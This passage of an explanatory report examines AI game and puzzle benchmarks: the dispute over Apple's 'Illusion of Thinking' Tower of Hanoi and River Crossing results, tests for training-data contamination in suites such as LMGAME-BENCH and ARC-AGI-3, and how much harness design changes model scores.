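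People can also get low scores that understate their ability. In Tang and colleagues' study, the 27 human participants succeeded at 72.0% of the game tasks, compared with 31.7% for the best AI agent. On the web tasks, they succeeded at only 7.3%, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. People are able to do web tasks such as booking cinema seats, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the participants needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules.

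*Realtime-Bench* is meant to measure how well a model acts under time pressure. Opus 5's score of 14% is a fair measure of that, but it would greatly understate how well the model plans.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper Apple released in June, tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger one step at a time. It started a public argument about whether reasoning models can reason at all.

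| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves | 7 to 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
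| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with $n$ | About 30 blocks |

The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and the last two were each compared with a version that answers without long reasoning. Each model had to write out the whole solution in one reply, without seeing the puzzle change after each move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was wrong. The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size.

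On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored almost zero on large ones. Near the puzzle size where their scores collapsed, the reasoning models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although most were far below their token limit. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle made no real difference.

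Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not learned to solve problems in a general way, and suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Impossible crossings and long answers

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the test set-up had caused the collapse. The paper credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

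The strongest objection was about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues tested puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but at most five pairs can cross with a boat that size. Those puzzles have no solution, so even a perfect player would have scored zero. A zero on them, like Gemini's zero on TextWorld, clearly does not show weak planning.

Lawsen's objection about Tower of Hanoi depends on how quickly the solution grows with the number of disks. To move $n$ disks, a player has to move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move.

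| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 13 or more disks, no model could have written a full answer within the limit, so a zero at 15 disks is not evidence about reasoning. But accuracy collapsed at about eight disks, where the full answer is 255 moves and takes up 4% of the limit. Although the prompt also asked models to list every move of any solution they tried while thinking, about 25 complete eight-disk lists would have fitted within the limit.

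Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, but argues that the models chose to stop. In someone else's rerun of the puzzle, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen then asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models could supply the method, but not that they could carry it out, because the program tracks all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use programs for a similar reason, and add that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data.

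Lawsen also quotes a Blocks World prompt that required the shortest sequence of moves, although the checker accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so some models may have failed while attempting a harder task than the checker required. The prompt printed in Apple's revised paper requires only a sequence of moves, not the shortest one.

### Apple's counter-reply

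In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended the rest of their findings.

Their best argument is that the errors come early. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list, but these models made wrong moves with plenty of room left in their output. In River Crossing, most models were already failing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the collapse remains even when the impossible cases are excluded.

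Small slips can add up over a long solution, as in the Sokoban corridors, but a constant rate of slips can't explain the collapse here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If "almost every time" means 95%, its error rate was about 0.17% per move. At that rate it would have solved about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. The chance of a wrong move must therefore have risen with the number of disks.

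Models also generate text partly at random, which might cause errors in a long answer. When Shojaee and colleagues switched this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, it did slightly worse. It failed at eight disks, where it had previously solved 18.2% of the puzzles.

The experiment in which models received a solution procedure is less convincing. For Checker Jumping, the procedure was to try every legal move and go back after a dead end, which adds little to the rules and takes many steps to follow. For Tower of Hanoi, the procedure was a good one, but the models probably knew it already, and they failed in carrying it out.

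### Tests with shorter answers and solvable crossings

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the argument on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each new request starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, in ten trials per size, and it wrote less per request once the puzzle was too hard for it to solve.

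Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the length of the answer was not the main problem. They are probably right, but their test also seems to have made each request independent, so the model could not keep track of its earlier moves. Tower of Hanoi can be solved with an easy rule. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. A player using this rule has to remember the direction and which disk moved last. With independent requests, the model would have had to work both out from the position each time.

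The team also had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This version struggled with as few as four disks. It usually made legal moves but moved disks back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), another study of Tower of Hanoi, also judged that token limits were not the main constraint. Its 30,000-token budget would have been enough to list the moves for 11 disks at Lawsen's rate.

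The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. It also solved the puzzles with two and three pairs and two seats, although most of the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. It did worst with four and five pairs and three seats.

The number of moves in a puzzle is a poor guide to how much planning it needs. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but it is easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. No actor is ever separated from their own agent, so the rule about rival agents never matters. The puzzle with five pairs and three seats is harder because pairs have to be split up, and few sequences of crossings work.

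### What survives of the Apple study

The collapse on Tower of Hanoi is still a valid finding. Reasoning models from the first half of 2025 failed at about eight disks, long before they reached their output limit, and a different model failed at about the same size when it had to give only a few moves at a time. The results for 13 or more disks and for six or more pairs should be discarded, because no model could have succeeded in that set-up.

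The surviving result, on Tower of Hanoi, is better evidence of unreliable execution than of weak planning. Someone who knows the simple rule can solve the puzzle without looking ahead, but has to apply the rule hundreds of times without losing track of the disks. River Crossing with three pairs requires more planning, and most of the models Apple tested failed at it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it, so this was a limit of particular models.

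Nobody appears to have published results for the four puzzles with models from late 2026. GPT-5 still showed the weakness in execution in the Sokoban corridors. Newer models may also have it to some degree, and a test that shows them the board after each move could miss it.

The broader claim that reasoning models might be near a fundamental barrier has not held up well. Thirteen months later, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which took much more general reasoning than solving the Tower of Hanoi.

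## Contamination: when the model already knows the game

Contamination is training data about a test that raises a model's score without giving it the ability the test is meant to measure. Whether something counts as contamination therefore depends on the ability being tested. Nearly every model's training data includes the rules of chess. This doesn't invalidate a test of chess skill, since players are expected to know how the pieces move, but it would invalidate a test of whether a model can work out the rules by experiment.

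### What a model may have met in training

Knowing a game's rules in advance is usually fair, and it gives a model little advantage because most prompts explain them anyway. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 are an exception, because discovering the rules is a large part of the task.

Strategy guides contain advice that applies to many positions, such as keeping the largest tile in a corner in 2048. A model that follows this advice plays 2048 well, so its score is a valid measure of skill at the game, but not valid evidence that the model can devise a strategy. One of the 2048 prompts in *LMGAME-BENCH* gives every model the advice about corners, which removes much of the advantage of having read it elsewhere.

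Exact levels and scripts are the most damaging form of contamination. If a model has memorized the moves that solve a Sokoban level, it can finish the level without using the board. Its score then measures memory, which is fair only if players are supposed to practise the level before the test.

Look-alikes are games generated in large numbers in the style of the test, and they don't have to match any test game exactly. A model trained on thousands of small grid puzzles learns a real skill, and its score on a new grid puzzle measures that skill fairly. The score misleads readers who take it as evidence that the model can handle anything unfamiliar. ARC Prize wants its scores to measure that broader ability, so look-alikes are a bigger problem for its benchmark than for a chess league.

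### Chess openings, a Super Mario level and a courtroom script

Strong human players memorise chess openings, and this helps their ratings, so a chess league for models can also count memorised openings as part of playing strength. They are a bigger problem for a tester who wants to measure planning, because ten memorised moves can give a weak planner a good position. Starting games from unusual positions would solve most of that problem. Memorised moves also run out as a game goes on, and in Game Arena the weaker models made most of their illegal moves late in the game.

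For Super Mario, *LMGAME-BENCH* allows a model to know that a block with a question mark can contain a mushroom, but treats knowledge of the level beyond the visible screen as contamination, because the score measures how far Mario gets. This is a sensible distinction, although even a model that remembers every pipe still has to jump the right distance. A memorised list of button presses would be much worse, since the model could follow it without using the pictures.

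In Ace Attorney, the player wins by presenting evidence that contradicts a witness. Fans have published transcripts of the cases, which show the testimony and how the defence defeats it. A model that remembers a transcript can pick the right evidence without noticing the contradiction, so its score is almost useless as a measure of reasoning. It is fair for a model to know how the game works in general, for example that wrong accusations carry a penalty.

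### Testing for memories of Super Mario

*LMGAME-BENCH* tested whether six models remembered the start of World 1-1, the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It shuffled the first ten frames and asked each model 15 times to restore the order. It scored the answers partly with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order and about 0 for a random one.

| Model | Accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
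| o3 | 31% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 23% | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.02 |
| Random order | 9% | -0.04 |

The paper calls the middle column pairwise accuracy, but the random score in that column is 9%, and guessing would put about half of all pairs in the right order. A random score of 9% fits the share of frames in the correct position.

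Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.71 between tau and rank (ignoring the sign, since rank 1 is best). The paper calls contamination from images negligible because this correlation is not statistically significant. But with six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

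Another problem is that the published correlations use the models' ranking in Super Mario with the harness on. Scores in that game varied so much between runs that most of the ranking could be luck, so even perfect memory of the level might not correlate with it.

The test can also suggest that a model has memorized a game when it hasn't. Someone who has never seen Super Mario could put some of the frames in order by noticing that Mario moves to the right, so a good result may come from understanding the pictures instead of remembering the game.

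The researchers also tested whether five models had memorised a description of World 1-1 from the fan site MarioWiki. They divided it into 18 segments and asked the models to write their own descriptions. They then used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, to measure how similar the descriptions were in meaning. The models' descriptions scored between 0.64 and 0.75 against the real one. The real descriptions of World 1-1 and World 1-2 scored higher against each other, at 0.84, so the researchers concluded that the models had not memorised the text.

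That comparison is weak because two descriptions from the same site are likely to share a style. Other figures in the paper support its conclusion better. The models also described World 1-2, and all five descriptions of World 1-2 were more similar to the real World 1-1 than the same model's description of World 1-1 was. Either the models did not know the layouts or this measure does not distinguish the two levels.

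### Overlap with the Ace Attorney script

The same method worked much better on Ace Attorney. *LMGAME-BENCH* had 11 models write the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases, then measured their similarity to the real scripts. o3's versions scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the correct cases but only about 0.6 against the wrong ones. The two real scripts also score 0.6 against each other, so o3's versions clearly contained information specific to each case.

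Across the 11 models, overlap with the scripts had a correlation of 0.77 with the game score. The researchers then changed the game's prompts to make memory less useful:

- They told the model to forget what it knew about the game.
- They required it to explain the cause, evidence and effect behind each action, and to judge whether it was relying on memory or reasoning.
- They replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and reworded the background and the main contradictions.

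The table shows seven of the models. Overlap is the sum of the two cases' similarity scores, so its maximum is 2. The last column comes from the benchmark's main results. These seem to use the changed version, because their ranking fits the correlation the paper reports after the changes.

| Model | Overlap | Score before the changes | Score in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.77 | 23 | 16 |
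| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.66 | 6 | 2 |
| o1 | 1.65 | 26 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.54 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 1.21 | 1 | 4 |

A model's recall of the scripts does not fully explain its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 reproduced the scripts about equally well, but o1 scored more than four times as high. More capable models may both remember more text and reason better, which would make recall and scores correlate even if memory did not help the models play.

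After the changes, the measured correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62 among six models, though the paper says it disappeared. Six models are too few to show a real drop, since the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about -0.4 to 0.95. If all 11 models had been in the second test, a correlation of 0.62 would have been significant.

The drop in each model's score is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13 of its 20 points and o1 lost 10 of its 26, as we would expect if both relied partly on memory. But the rewording may also have made the contradictions harder to spot, and a difference of a few points between single runs could be chance.

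The researchers also had o3 grade the models' reasoning after the changes, and its grades correlated strongly with the new ranking. They call this an independent evaluation, although o3 was one of the six models and ranked first.

### Recognising a game from a screenshot

In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested for contamination more simply, by showing screenshots to a Google Gemini model and checking whether it could name each game and describe how it works. They compared three existing suites with their own 12 games, built in Unreal Engine 5.

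| Suite | Games | Named | Mechanics described |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| *LMGAME-BENCH* | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| *Orak* | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The 0% naming rate confirms that the games were new to this model, though this was expected because they were unpublished. The figures for mechanics are harder to interpret. In BALROG, the model described the mechanics of all six games but named only four, so it must have inferred some mechanics from the pictures or recognised the genre. It may have done the same for half of the new games. One of them is a side-scrolling platform game, and anyone familiar with Super Mario could guess that the player has to run and jump.

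Recognition also doesn't show that a score is too high. The model recognised every game in *LMGAME-BENCH*, but most models in that benchmark did not clearly beat random play in Super Mario and 2048. The screenshot test can suggest that a model knows a game, but testers still have to check whether that knowledge raises its score.

### Does a new position protect the test?

*LMGAME-BENCH* ran no contamination tests on Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush or Sokoban. It argues that these games have so many possible states that overlap with the training data is negligible. This is right for exact positions in 2048. The board has 16 squares, and each can be empty or hold one of 11 tiles up to 2048, which gives at most $12^{16}$ arrangements, or about 180,000 trillion, too many for any model to have memorised the right move for each.

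But the number of possible states matters only if the test draws new ones. Sokoban has no random element, so a fixed set of levels always starts from the same boards, and one published solution per level is enough to contaminate the test.

Testing a model on new positions also doesn't prevent contamination from strategy guides, because their advice applies to positions the reader has never seen. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) tested this in *Cards Against Contamination* with a small model, SmolLM3-3B, and a new card game. They generated 2,000 examples of expert play, added a written explanation to each move, and mixed them with 8,000 ordinary training examples. After 600 training steps, the model's win rate in games it hadn't seen rose from 16% to 30%.

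The size of the effect is less certain than the direction. The paper reports no copy trained only on the 8,000 ordinary examples, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the game material. Formatting could also have affected the result, because the test replaces any unreadable answer with a random legal move. According to the paper, the language models it tested played worse than random, so a change in how often SmolLM3 gave readable answers could have raised or lowered its win rate.

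One could also fairly object to calling this contamination. The model learned to play the game better, as a person would by studying expert games, and that improvement should raise its score on a test of skill at that game. The gain is a problem for Alrashed and colleagues because they want the game to measure strategic reasoning in general, and, as with training on Sokoban, such gains may transfer only to similar tasks.

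The code that generates new games can also end up in training data. Alrashed and colleagues searched C4, a large public set of web text used for training, and found Zork and other text adventures. In a public collection of program code, they also found traces of the entire code of the text-game generator TextWorld. A model that has learned from this code could know the generator's stock of rooms, objects and puzzles even if every game it plays is new. Such searches give direct evidence of exposure, but outsiders cannot run them on the private training data of frontier models.

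### Games built from scratch

Before releasing their games, Lin and colleagues searched the web for the games' exact names, rules, task phrases and scoring events, and excluded anything they found. They bought some of the scenery from a public marketplace but designed the levels, events and winning conditions themselves. No published walkthrough therefore existed at the time of the first tests.

Using a new game doesn't rule out familiarity with the genre. In several of the new games, players collect, prepare and deliver items to fill orders, much as they do in many commercial games. A new game also offers less protection against contamination once people write about it or share recordings of it, because later models may train on that material.

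Alrashed and colleagues made the cards in their game, TCG-Bench, replaceable. Two players start with ten life points each and play cards to reduce the other's to zero. The code for the general rules is public, but the 30 cards used for official tests are not. If those cards leak, the researchers can write new ones and keep the rest of the benchmark.

The cards aren't fully private, because a model has to read their descriptions in order to play. Models such as Gemini and Grok run on their developers' servers, so those companies receive the descriptions during the test. Storing the originals offline, as the researchers do, can't prevent that, and the paper concedes that nobody can prove immunity to contamination.

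The paper's own results suggest that replacing the cards would not keep scores comparable over time, although the paper also says it would. Against the same opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and about 19% with a public set. A new private set could differ just as much. The researchers would have to run some of the same models on both sets to tell whether lower scores came from harder cards or a weaker new model.

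### Changing the rules of a game the player has learned

Another defence is to alter a game and see whether a player's knowledge still works. Lin and colleagues ran a useful version of this experiment, although they were studying self-improvement. Four models each played ten rounds of five games. After each round, the model reviewed its play and wrote itself a short strategy guide for the next one. In their game LastStand, floor tiles fall away one at a time and the player has to avoid falling.

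The researchers then tried each model's best guide on three variants. The table shows how much the guide changed the model's survival time compared with playing the same version without a guide.

| Model | Original game | New random seed | Tiles fall in clusters | Falling tiles track the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +305% | +166% | -36% | +12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +437% | +175% | -72% | +6% |
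| Claude Opus 4.7 | +201% | -45% | -76% | -21% |
| GPT-5.5 | +130% | +57% | +79% | +6% |

The guides from Gemini and the two Claude models recommended moving as little as possible, which works when tiles fall one at a time but fails badly when a cluster disappears. GPT-5.5's guide recommended moving briefly and then checking again. It helped least in the original game but was the only one that helped in every variant. With so few games per model, the percentages are rough, but the drop for both Claude models in the cluster version is large.

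Testing on a new random level is therefore a weaker check than changing a rule. Three of the four guides still helped when only the random seed changed, so a tester who stopped there would have thought those three contained general advice.

The researchers could separate knowledge from difficulty in this experiment by testing the model on the same variant with and without the guide. Knowledge from training is harder to remove. If a model plays ordinary chess well but a variant badly, the variant may be harder for everyone, or the model may have relied on memorised strategy. Comparing several models would help a little, since some have probably seen less chess than others.

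### Games released after training ended

A game that did not exist when a model was trained can't have leaked into its training data. OpenAI makes this argument about Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed the model, working in OpenAI's Codex software, beating a randomised daily challenge in the game, which it can't have memorised a solution to during training.

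The game is a sequel, so the model could still have learned much of what it needed from guides to the original Slay the Spire. An agent with web access could also read new guides while it plays. One successful run, without a success rate or a human comparison, shows only that the model can win.

This protection is also temporary. A model trained the following year may have read what players had since written about the sequel, so if it scores higher than the older model, the improvement could come from guides. Alrashed and colleagues add that the delay between publication and training is getting shorter.

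### How look-alikes can beat a hidden set

Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them. It doesn't prevent a developer from training on very similar games. Suppose that a benchmark's designers have 20 mechanics, such as sliding blocks and doors with switches, and use three in each game. There are 1,140 possible combinations. A developer who knows the mechanics from the public games, but has never seen a hidden one, generates 5,000 games at random. The chance that a particular combination is missing from them is

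$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1140}\right)^{5000} \approx 1.2\%$$

Nearly 99% of the hidden games would therefore have the same combination of mechanics as at least one training game. The model would still have to solve a new level, but would seldom have to work out a new kind of game.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this for the earlier ARC benchmarks, which use static puzzles. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating the process can produce millions of examples. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it.

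ARC Prize's main published evidence of contamination is a passage from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, while the ARC website shows people each number as a colour. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor the colours, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the website's colours. The model evidently recognised an ARC puzzle from the format alone.

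This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material, but weak evidence that its score was too high. ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019, and a model could have learned which number stands for which colour from ordinary web pages and code. Knowing that 3 means green does not reveal the rule of a new puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025*, which reported the passage in January 2026, states that the size of any benefit is unknown.

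Competition entries show more directly that developers can prepare for a hidden set of puzzles. The winning entry of the 2025 contest used a model of only four billion parameters and relied heavily on generated puzzles. It also kept training on each new puzzle during the test, so its result can't be attributed to the generated puzzles alone. Such preparation can be open and within the rules. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet as reporting in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3, after training on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 75.7% on the semi-private ones. Chollet considered this a real advance in adapting to new tasks.

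### Why ARC-AGI-3 has three sets of games

As a remedy, *ARC-AGI-3* proposes making the hidden games different in kind from the public ones. In the example above, suppose the hidden games draw on 40 mechanics, of which only 20 appear in public. Then only 1,140 of the 9,880 possible combinations, or about 12%, consist entirely of public mechanics. A developer who knew only the public mechanics could generate five million games and still cover no more than that 12%.

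ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games are meant to show people the format, and they deliberately leave out many of the mechanics in the hidden games. The benchmark has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every hidden one, so developers now have much less material to imitate.

The hidden games form two sets so that a leak while testing a frontier model would not compromise the competition. Frontier models run on their developers' servers, so testing one on the semi-private games means sending the games to its developer, which creates a small risk of a leak. The fully private games are used only in the competition, where entries run offline.

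ARC Prize never uses the public games for official scores. It also wants to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark, whether through training on look-alike games or through harnesses built around the public games. It can inspect a harness but not a closed model's training data, so enforcing the rule against look-alike training depends on developers' honesty.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Training on the public games would produce a gap in this direction, but if the public games are easier, that alone could explain it. If they are harder, the gap is suspicious. ARC Prize's own documents contradict each other about which set is harder, so comparing the scores can't settle whether the model had trained on the public games.

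GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games raises the question of contamination again. The separation between the public and semi-private sets makes it unlikely that Astra simply imitated the 25 public games. But a developer could also train a model on thousands of newly invented grid games with hidden rules, and a sufficiently varied collection could cover many mechanics that ARC Prize has never published. Astra's low action counts could reflect either fast learning or experience with similar games, since both would reduce the need for exploration.

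Reasoning records might help to distinguish them. A model that had trained on look-alikes might use a standard vocabulary for the mechanics or name a game's goal before it had any evidence. ARC Prize staff did this kind of reading for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, going through 160 replays and reasoning records. But with the harness that produced Astra's 99.9%, OpenAI's system hides the private reasoning from ARC Prize, which can read only the model's visible notes and actions. A stronger test would give Astra new games in a quite different format, with human players as a baseline, and see whether it still learns them as quickly.

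## How much of the score comes from the harness

Every game score belongs to a model and a harness together. Harness dependence is the degree to which the score changes when the model stays the same and the harness changes. If $S(m, h)$ is the score of model $m$ with harness $h$, the model's harness dependence between two harnesses is

$$\Delta(m) = S(m, h_2) - S(m, h_1)$$

A large $\Delta$ changes a ranking only when models gain unequal amounts. In ARC Prize's results from late 2026, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added about 17 points for Claude Fable 5.2, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, and Astra overtook Fable. The gains differ partly because scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that starts at 81% can gain at most 19 points.

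### General settings and help with one game

Some parts of a harness, such as keeping the model's earlier reasoning or summarising a long history, would be just as useful for repairing software as for playing a game. Other parts, such as a map of a Pokémon cave, a hint about which block to push, or a program that already contains the rules, help only with a particular game. When a harness includes this game-specific help, the score partly reflects the work of the person who wrote it.

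A program that encodes a game's rules counts as help from the harness if the tester supplies it, because the model no longer has to discover the rules. If the model writes the program during play, from its own observations, it still discovers the rules itself. Even then, the harness may include an instruction to write such a program, which a designer would probably think to add only after learning that the games run on fixed rules.

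*ARC-AGI-3* is stricter. It objects to harnesses built around the public games and to any harness that includes strategies for ARC-style games in general, even if the designer has never seen the test games.

The object list that *LMGAME-BENCH* can send instead of a screenshot is hard to classify because it requires code written for each game but contains no advice on how to play.

### lmgame-Bench with its modules on and off

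Ten of the models that *LMGAME-BENCH* tested in spring 2025 could read images, so they could play all six games both with and without the harness. Across these 60 pairs of model and game, the average score beat random play in 36 (60%) without the harness and in 52 (86.7%) with it. These counts are generous because they include even tiny margins, such as Llama 4 Maverick's 10.3 in Tetris against 10.2 for random play.

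The benchmark also tested six models with the perception and memory modules switched on separately. On Sokoban, only perception made much difference. OpenAI's o4-mini put 1.3 boxes on their targets from a bare screenshot, 1.3 with memory added and 5.3 with the perception module's object list. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 1.0 to 6.0 with the object list, so most of its trouble had been in reading the board. Three models scored zero under every condition.

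The pattern was different on 2048. The table gives the logarithmic score, which rises by ten points each time the ordinary score doubles. Random play gets 100.4.

| Model | Neither module | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
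| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

Memory raised GPT-4o's score from about 130 ordinary points to about 1,660. Random play gets about 1,050, much more than GPT-4o scored without memory. Without memory, GPT-4o was probably repeating moves that no longer changed the board, which a record of recent moves would have revealed. Some of the improvement may also be due to the reflections, which o3 wrote.

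The paper concludes that the two modules together amplify the differences between models. That is true of Sokoban, where the best model's lead over the models stuck at zero grew from 1.3 boxes to 5.3. But on 2048, the harness shrank the gap between the best and worst of these six models from 76 points to 15. The noise between runs also shrank, but by less, so $D$, the ratio of the spread between models to the spread between runs, fell from about 1.8 to 1.2. These are rough values from three runs per model. The likely reason for the drop is that, without memory, 2048 mostly separated the models that could keep track of their own moves from those that couldn't, and the harness keeps track of moves for all of them.

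In Super Mario, the harness had no consistent effect. With it, o3's distance rose from 1,955 to 3,445 units and o1's fell from 1,434 to 855, each in a single run.

### Pokémon with unlike harnesses

Claude, Gemini and GPT models have all played Pokémon in public, with quite different amounts of help. In February 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the screen image, a basic memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. The model beat three of the eight gym leaders in Pokémon Red. In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, using a harness built by the independent developer Joel Zhang. The harness also read information from the game's memory and let Gemini call separately prompted copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

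Finishing the game is a better result than beating three gym leaders, but it doesn't show that Gemini was the better player. Zhang himself warned against comparing the two runs, because the models had different tools and received different information.

Gemini's two runs are better evidence of the harness's effect. Google reported that the first took about 813 hours and the second about 406. Zhang was still changing the harness during the first run, but it did not change during the second. Luck may explain some of the difference, since there was only one run of each.

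GPT-5.6 Sol had less help when it beat Pokémon FireRed in 2026, with a harness that, according to OpenAI, provided only images. Comparing it with another model that also received only images would be fairer, but the two harnesses can still differ in what they keep from earlier turns. If both models finish the game, readers also need published step counts to tell which did better.

A model can build some of the harness itself. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that started Pokémon Red and Emerald with no memory, no hand-made tools and no built-in knowledge of the game. As it played, the model stored memories, wrote reusable routines, set up helper agents and revised its own prompt. The system reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-made harness. The result doesn't cover the later parts of the games, where hand-made tools might matter more.

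### What the first ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded

ARC Prize meant its first official harness to be as plain as possible. The harness gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. According to OpenAI, it caused two kinds of forgetting.

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and any brief notes it had written next to them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn.

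The harness also kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the conversation, enough for at most 42 pictures of the game. On the public games, the human baseline averages about 94 actions per level and reaches 578 on the longest. A model that took as many actions as the human baseline would therefore often no longer have the start of a level in its conversation by the time it finished.

Visible notes were supposed to make up for the lost reasoning, since the prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. But ARC Prize explained in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread from 1 June, that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1". This left them with neither notes nor private reasoning from earlier turns. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly, but did not retest the six models it had already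 scored because that would have cost about $40,000.

GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4%, was presumably one of those six. If so, its score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different prompts, and the new wording may explain some of the apparent progress. The launch scores have a similar problem because some models wrote notes and others didn't.

The missing history may also have led people to misdiagnose the models. ARC Prize analysed replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found cases where a model noticed what an action did but never combined such observations into a general rule, and cases where a model finished a level without learning anything it could use on the next. These are real failures of the model and harness together, but a capable player who forgot its thoughts after every move would probably fail in the same ways. ARC Prize also found that models mistook a new game for a familiar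 one, which is harder to blame on the harness.

### OpenAI's two settings

When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

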